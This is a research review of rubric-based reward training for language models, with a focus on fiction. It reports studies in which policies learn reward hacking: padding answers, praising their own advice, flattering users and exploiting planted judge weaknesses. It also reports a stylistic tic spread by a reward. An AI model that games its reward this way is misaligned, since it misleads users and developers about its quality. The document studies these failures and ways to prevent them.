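A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two causes in experiments on medicine and science.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more advanced models checked the training judge's verdicts. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

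The weak judge's errors also affected results on HealthBench. The policy's score there peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types of error. Both judges made the three types in nearly the same proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. The last column of the table shows how each type might appear with the furniture story.

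| Judge's error | Share of errors | Possible equivalent in fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Gives credit when a response meets only part of a criterion | 36% | The criterion asks for both sisters to have a reason for what they want, but only one does |
| Treats something unstated as if the response had stated it | 35% | The judge supplies a motive that nothing in the story suggests |
| Accepts something related, or merely on the same topic | 29% | The ending mentions an earlier moment without changing its meaning |

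Splitting compound criteria would help with partial credit in fiction as much as in medicine. Unstated content is harder to handle in stories. A medical rubric can require a response to state its advice outright, but a story rubric with a similar requirement would reward spelling everything out. The judge therefore has to distinguish a motive that the story implies from one that the judge has invented.

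Even with the strong judge, gaps in the rubric led to reward hacking. When the panel used the rubric to compare the trained medical model's responses with the untrained model's, it preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised the responses' scores for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered those for conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

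About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy met more of the first kind of criterion and slightly fewer of the second. This doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. Only AI judges compared the responses, but they often favour longer texts, so their preference for the untrained model's shorter responses is fairly convincing evidence that quality fell.

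The same could happen with a story rubric that rewards imagery, backstory and thematic depth but doesn't penalise padding. The omitted-criteria theorem predicts this kind of loss, and a more accurate judge can't prevent it.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses became when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's rubric scores peaked. Developers training a model to write fiction could use this sign to decide when to consult human readers, but it wouldn't reveal qualities missing from the rubric.

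### Telling excellent answers apart

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for rubrics by examining where a reward's errors do the most harm. They assume that the starting model's responses are spread evenly from worst to best and that the reward may rank them in the wrong order. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of a response with reward *u* by a factor proportional to e^(u/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The top-scoring tenth of responses makes up 15% of the trained model's output at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1.

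Errors among the highest-scoring responses therefore matter more as training moves the policy further from its starting point. In the researchers' calculations, a reward that reversed the order of the best responses worked well at first and then failed badly. A reward that ranked only the top 10% correctly soon performed almost as well as a perfect reward.

This is a problem for preference models because a policy rarely produces excellent drafts for people to compare. Developers can add responses from stronger models, but the reward model may then learn superficial features of those models' style. Adding 5,000 such responses didn't help a Bradley–Terry model in these tests, though the researchers note that other teams have succeeded with up to 20 million examples. A rubric can describe the important difference between two excellent responses without referring to their style.

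GPT-4.1 built such rubrics by writing criteria for each prompt, then refining them by looking for differences between two strong responses. The table shows how this affected the trained policy's win rate against another model and how often the rubric identified the better of two strong responses.

| How the rubric was built | Win rate, medicine | Win rate, finance | Accuracy on strong responses |
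|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| With one pair of good responses | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| With one pair of excellent responses | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| With four pairs of excellent responses | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| With four pairs of excellent, varied responses | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

In longer runs, policies trained with the simpler rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained with rubrics written from excellent, varied responses maintained their performance much longer. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, but scores on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics improved too.

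The evidence that rubrics outperform preference models is weaker than the evidence that better rubrics outperform worse ones. The theory applies to any reward, and rubrics also do poorly on excellent responses. Even refined rubrics were correct less than half the time, partly because the researchers counted ties as errors. Zhang and colleagues didn't test fiction either. In one medical example, a new criterion was whether the response called for urgent imaging. Two excellent stories may not differ in any way that can be stated so clearly.

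### Length, flattery and self-praise

Developers have long associated preference training with padded answers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. In the 2024 study of DPO and similar methods, smaller models relied more on length than larger ones, and correcting for length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

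Rubrics don't eliminate reward hacking. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with human-written rubrics and raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 30.0% to 46.4%. Its length-adjusted win rate barely changed, from 28.2% to 28.0%, so longer answers seem to account for the whole gain. The researchers also cite an earlier report in which a policy adds a sentence calling its own advice the most relevant, and the judge accepts the claim.

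*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists a flattering tone among the hacks already seen in rubric-trained models. Flattery probably matters less in fiction than in advice, because a story offers few chances to compliment its reader.

To study how reward hacks develop, Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a test environment with weaknesses planted in the judge. The judge added a bonus of 0.5 to its usual rubric score if a response had a chosen feature: particular words, a set format, blessings, or self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with one bonus at a time, on general instructions and on medical questions. The model learned to collect the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the rewarded behaviour may have been too rare for the model to learn.

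In the general-instruction runs, the hack took hold at step 116 for particular words, step 301 for format and step 478 for self-praise. The more often a feature accompanied good responses early in training, the sooner the hack took hold, and the medical runs followed the same pattern. If the pattern holds for fiction, a policy would most quickly overuse features that good drafts already tend to have, such as sensory detail or a quiet closing image. This overuse would also be hard to spot, because each story might look fine on its own.

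Tests that compare responses can miss such hacks. The model that learned self-praise from general instructions scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without a bonus, and it also did worse on WritingBench. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares responses, it scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pairwise judge favored the same habits that the planted weakness had rewarded. This is another reason not to rely on pairwise win rates alone when testing a model trained on comparisons.

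### Changing the rubric before or during training

Several methods try to slow reward hacking by making the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step. It scores all drafts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Suppose one draft leads its group by 3 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of three. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of counting, both drafts lead by 1.5 points on average, but the variance of the lead is 2.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second. Training therefore rewards improvement across several criteria more consistently than a trick that raises the score on only one.

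*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a criterion when all eight drafts get full marks on it. GPT-5.4 looks for remaining differences between the drafts and writes a new criterion. The other criteria stay as they are. Unlike Rubric Curriculum RL, *RARE* has no fixed schedule.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric before training begins. One model writes a poor response that still meets every criterion, and another model checks that the flaw is real. The method then revises the rubric to catch the flaw, and repeats the process for up to seven rounds. Asking a model to describe possible flaws without writing the bad response worked much less well.

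Rezaei and colleagues add criteria to the rubric throughout training. At each step, a model compares responses from the current policy with those from an earlier version and writes criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. The reward comes from a judge that scores each response separately against the longer rubric. Writing new criteria from comparisons worked better than writing them from single responses.

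| Remedy | Source | Result compared with an unchanged rubric | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping criteria at random | Yang and colleagues | Trusted judge's late-training score up 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science, for the largest model | Medicine and science |
| Replacing saturated criteria | Tian and colleagues | Average script score up from 72.0 to 75.8 out of 100 | Video scripts |
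| Attacking the rubric before training | Yang and colleagues | Length-controlled win rate up 0.7 to 6.2 points, depending on the model | General requests |
| Adding criteria from comparisons | Rezaei and colleagues | Length-controlled win rate up from 28.0% to 31.5% | General requests |

Replacing saturated criteria has the best evidence for creative writing. In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story got full marks for including the required elements. The new criterion required the story's explanation to account for its earlier events. A script that revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure got zero because this left the supernatural events unexplained.

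Five computer science PhD students also compared 60 pairs of scripts. They preferred the script from the model trained with changing criteria in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric model's script in 13, with no clear winner in the other 9. Repeating this comparison with screenwriters would be useful. On WritingBench, the method's advantage was very small, at 8.34 against 8.26 out of 10.

Scripts scored higher on average when the new criteria penalised flaws (75.8) than when they rewarded merits (74.0). This fits Sibley's exception for features that rule out a quality. It is also some evidence against the worry that penalties produce timid writing, but only for these scripts, and the same model wrote the criteria and did the scoring.

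Random dropping mostly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the trusted judge's score for the largest model fell by about 22 points from its peak without dropping and by 16 with half the criteria dropped, while the peaks were similar. Late in training without dropping, responses to the science prompts consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. A developer who could stop at the peak would gain little from random dropping. But finding the peak requires a trusted judge, ideally human readers for fiction. Dropping similar criteria together helped more, because random dropping often left a near-duplicate that rewarded the same shortcut.

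Attacking the rubric automates one half of Sadler's test, the search for poor work that meets every criterion. This method led to the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics, including every comparison that controlled for length or style. For fiction, it would need a judge that can recognise a dull story with no listed faults, and AI judges do poorly at that kind of distinction.

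### Fresh expert feedback

The remedies that change the rubric depend on an AI model to decide what counts as a flaw or an improvement, so none of them can make up for taste the model lacks. New feedback from outside can correct for this, and Ye and Benton tested how much its timing matters.

They trained a fresh copy of the policy with each of the critique-trained judges from different rounds of training. The judges from the second and third rounds produced the full gain, but the first-round judge didn't. It had seen critiques only of the untrained model's stories, while the later two had also learned from critiques of stories by partly trained models. All the judges agreed with Opus about equally well on the untrained model's stories, so a test on those stories wouldn't have shown which judge was better.

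The method would take much more time if people wrote the critiques. Its smallest version started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each later round. If a writer took 20 minutes to read a story and write a critique, the starting set alone would take 1,000 hours.

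## What released models' writing shows

A released model goes through several stages of training with many different rewards, and developers rarely publish the details, so it is hard to trace a habit in the model's writing to one kind of feedback. OpenAI's account of why its models kept mentioning goblins is an exception, because the company could inspect the rewards as well as the text.

### OpenAI's goblins

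According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. No test score had fallen. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it when they investigated the model's verbal tics.

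The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. Part of this difference comes from the personality's instructions, which were to use language playfully and to enjoy the strangeness of the world.

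OpenAI then compared responses to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for encouraging the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with either word higher. OpenAI calls this a "reward signal" and doesn't describe its form. Either a rubric with a criterion for playfulness or a reward model trained on people's choices could have had this effect. The episode is good evidence that rewarding a style can teach a model to overuse particular words, but it doesn't show which kind of feedback is more likely to do so.

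The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the model mentioned creatures more often and some of its responses became training examples for later models. Many of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

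OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed its coding tool, Codex, to avoid mentioning creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

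OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without the reward, which would test its explanation directly. The explanation is still convincing for GPT-5.4, because the habit was concentrated where the reward applied and grew during training. It is less clear how much of the first rise, after GPT-5.1, had the same cause.

The goblins resemble the planted reward hacks that Wang and colleagues studied. In that study, a policy was quickest to overuse features that already accompanied good responses. One goblin in a playful answer can be charming, so a judge who sees one or two drafts at a time has no reason to mark it down.

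### Kimi K2's judge

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025, and much more is known about the model's reward than about how it affected the writing. For creative writing and other tasks without a checkable answer, the model judged its own drafts. Moonshot first trained it as a judge on a mix of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it compared the drafts for each prompt in pairs, using written criteria, and ranked them. Like Rubric Curriculum RL, this method combines listed criteria with relative scoring.

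The criteria came in three groups:

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Core values | Clarity and relevance; conversational fluency and engagement; an objective and grounded tone |
| Rules against reward hacking | No opening compliments to the user or the question; no explaining why the response is good |
| Task-specific | Criteria that Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of instruction |

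Moonshot could make some criteria mandatory, but the judge could weigh the others against its own preferences, so the written list doesn't fully determine the reward. Moonshot also kept updating the judge with results from tasks that a program can check, in the hope that this would improve its judgement on subjective tasks too. For creative writing, Moonshot made the policy's word choices more random early in training than later, so that the policy would try varied drafts before settling on what worked.

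Moonshot warns that these criteria may favour responses that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous, because the core criteria reward a single, clear answer and the rules meant to stop one kind of reward hacking discourage disclaimers and hedging as well as self-praise. Comparing drafts could make this worse, since Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive tone sways AI judges much more when they compare responses than when they score each one separately.

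The core criteria also suit chat responses better than stories. Under the clarity criterion, the judge should favour responses without unnecessary detail, but a story may depend on a detail that seems unnecessary at first, or on an ending that leaves a question open. The task-specific criteria could correct for this.

Kimi K2 won 85.0% of its comparisons on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2 and 54.5% on the benchmark's hard prompts. An AI judge made those comparisons, so the test resembles the training. The result also can't show how much the reward contributed, because the model differs from its rivals in pretraining, size and much else. Moonshot expects the overconfidence based on its own criteria, but doesn't report how often it occurs in stories or elsewhere.

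### Measuring sameness

Readers complain that AI writing is all alike. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) compared 5,760 poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 3,692 poems from the websites of two American poetry organisations. Quatrains, or four-line stanzas, made up 67% of GPT-3.5's stanzas and 60% of GPT-4's, but 17% of the human poets'. The models also used rhyme, the pronoun "we", and words such as "heart", "embrace", "echoes" and "whispers" more often than the human poets did.

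The choice of prompts explains little of the gap in quatrains. About 17% of the requests were for forms that normally use four-line stanzas, such as ballads, compared with 9% of the human sample. GPT-4 even wrote five quatrains in response to a request for a limerick. Its sonnets almost always had exactly 14 lines, whereas human poets sometimes break that rule on purpose. For example, Bino Realuyo's "Euler's Equation" has 15 lines and ends with "a rebellion, the fifteenth line of a sonnet".

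These models are now old, and the comparison can't show where their habits came from. Annotators may have rewarded simple rhymes, which the general readers in Porter and Machery's experiment seemed to enjoy. The habits may also have come from pretraining. Walsh and colleagues note that famous poems are probably overrepresented in the pretraining data, and most English verse before the twentieth century had a regular metre.

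*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot queries. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 for a perfect match. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as close, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical answers.

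Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a fair comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1, though the paper's current version calls this only a reference for the scale. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, even if their ideas have nothing in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs were above 0.8, even with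 a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

They also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, which avoids embeddings. A response could contain more than one comparison.

| Metaphor for time | 15 newer models | 43 models from the original study |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
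| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

So the models' writing about time has one dominant idea and many rare ones, not two main ideas. Time also produced some of the least varied writing of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Neither study shows that people would do better. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a model that constantly uses the metaphor may just be reproducing what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors for comparison, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

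Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each of several hundred responses and pairs. Reward models and AI judges matched the average human ratings less well when the responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because any judge's scores correlate less with human ratings when those ratings hardly vary. But it still matters for training, because if people like two metaphors equally and a reward model consistently scores one higher, the policy learns to write that one and not the other.

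### Where in training the variety goes

Researchers can find out which stage of training removes the variety by testing saved copies of one model from each stage. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*Verbalized Sampling*, 2025) did this with Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They asked each copy for many poems from the same opening line and defined diversity as 100% minus the poems' average similarity.

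| Stage | Diversity of poems |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 45.4% |
| After imitating sample answers | 20.8% |
| After DPO on preferences | 10.8% |

Each stage roughly halved the variety, and imitation removed more than twice as many percentage points as DPO did. Preference training therefore explains only part of the loss, at least for this model. Some of the lost variety was also not worth having. A model with only pretraining may wander off the subject or stop writing verse, and this measure counts both as diversity.

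*Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares fiction from different training stages in one family of models and reports that training after pretraining narrows the stories' themes, emotions and style. It also cites earlier work in which RLHF reduced variety compared with imitation alone.

None of these comparisons includes a model trained on a rubric. Rubrics don't seem to prevent entropy loss, though. Motwani and colleagues trained a policy on absolute rubric scores, without any human preference data, and it lost about a quarter of its entropy.

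### A preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues blame part of the loss on what they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more when they are familiar or easy to process. If annotators judge text this way, they will favour the more conventional of two equally good responses. The researchers express this as:

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the text under the base model)

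The base model has had only pretraining, and the probability it assigns to a text measures how typical the text is. If α is above zero, typical text gets a bonus.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more typical response was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

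Typical responses got higher ratings, but this doesn't establish that annotators were biased, because equally correct responses can differ in quality. A fluent, well-organised response is more probable under a base model than a clumsy one, and also more helpful. The responses were also general chatbot answers, and readers may want more surprise from a story.

The same data are evidence against blaming pairwise preferences in particular, because the annotators rated responses one at a time and Zhang and colleagues formed the pairs afterwards. If the bias is real, it affects absolute scores too.

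AI judges may also prefer typical text. In four further datasets, the preferred response was the more typical one about 54% to 62% of the time, and the labels in one of those datasets came from GPT-4. These checks didn't control for correctness. If AI judges do have this bias, a rubric would remove it only to the extent that its criteria limit the judge's discretion, and a criterion such as "The imagery is vivid" still leaves a good deal of discretion.

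A small bias can have a large effect because training amplifies it. For responses of equal quality, the ideal solution to the usual RLHF problem is:

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β)

As before, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose three metaphors for time are equally good and the base model uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Raising those probabilities to a power and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives:

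| Metaphor | Base model | Exponent of 2 | Exponent of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 66% | 92% |
| Thief | 30% | 24% | 7% |
| Loom | 20% | 11% | 1% |

Mixed tastes can narrow a model's writing too, but this mechanism works even if every annotator has the same mild preference.

The estimate of 0.57 has to be rescaled before it goes into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as the average log probability per token, and the formula uses the total for the whole text. For a story of 300 tokens, the equivalent α is 0.57/300, or 0.0019, so with β at 0.1 the exponent is only 1.02. Even an exponent this close to 1 has some effect, because total log probabilities differ a lot between long texts. If one of two equally good stories has an average log probability 0.2 higher, training would roughly triple its odds against the other. This would noticeably narrow a model's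 fiction, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model would keep telling nearly the same story.

### Getting the variety back with a prompt

Some models keep writing nearly the same story. Zhang and colleagues asked a model three times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanished and left a man called Liam, and one side of the bed was cold. A model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same one, about a fork in the road, each time.

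The remedy they propose, verbalized sampling, needs no training. The user asks for several responses at once, each with an estimate of its probability. With this prompt, the "Without a goodbye" stories were about an email from a childhood friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables. People rated the variety of pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

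| Task | One response per request | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking for many answers, though it tested this partly on simple factual questions.

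Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the metaphors that their labelling model could classify. But the share of metaphors that the labelling model couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the number of distinct ideas didn't increase significantly. The researchers didn't check whether the metaphors were good.

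If a prompt can bring back variety, training can't have erased it and has mostly changed what the model writes by default. One would expect this from rewards based on each draft's quality, because they don't penalize a policy for writing its safest good story every time.

### Paying for variety during training

A developer can change that by adding variety to the reward. In its simplest form:

reward = quality + λ × distance from the other drafts

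The weight λ sets how much quality the policy should give up for variety. Suppose a conventional story has a quality of 0.80 and a distance of 0.1 from the other drafts, while a stranger one has a quality of 0.70 and a distance of 0.5. With λ at 0.2, the conventional story scores higher, at 0.82 against 0.80. With λ at 0.3, the stranger one scores higher, at 0.85 against 0.83, and the policy moves towards a story the judge rated lower. The distance is also a proxy, and a policy could raise it by going off topic.

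In 2025, Chung and colleagues took a related approach to creative writing by adding a deviation term to the DPO objective. *Narrative Flattening* describes this as one of the attempts to retain variety. An earlier method, in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024), compares groups of responses instead of single ones, so the preference data can reflect variety within a group. For fiction, this method scored better than ordinary DPO on a 14-test rubric, which suggests that training for variety need not make individual stories worse.

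In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) try to limit the loss of quality by letting a model write more freely only in parts of a text. The model learns to insert a marker where it should write more like a base model, and it writes like a fully trained model elsewhere. They report more diverse stories with no loss of quality, and annotators rated its writing as more creative than the ordinary trained model's in 70.3% of cases. A reader can find a story more creative without thinking it better, so this figure doesn't settle how much the variety lowers quality.

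Two more recent methods also build variety into training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train for quality and diversity together, with special tokens that each stand for a different mode of answering. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first gives the base model more pretraining on varied creative texts. This doesn't preserve the ability to follow instructions, so the method restores it by applying the difference between the parameters of the original instruction-trained model and its base, at an adjustable strength. Reinforcement learning comes last, which makes sense if the reward can only favour drafts that the policy already sometimes writes. Tulu 3 had lost more than half of its variety before preference training began.
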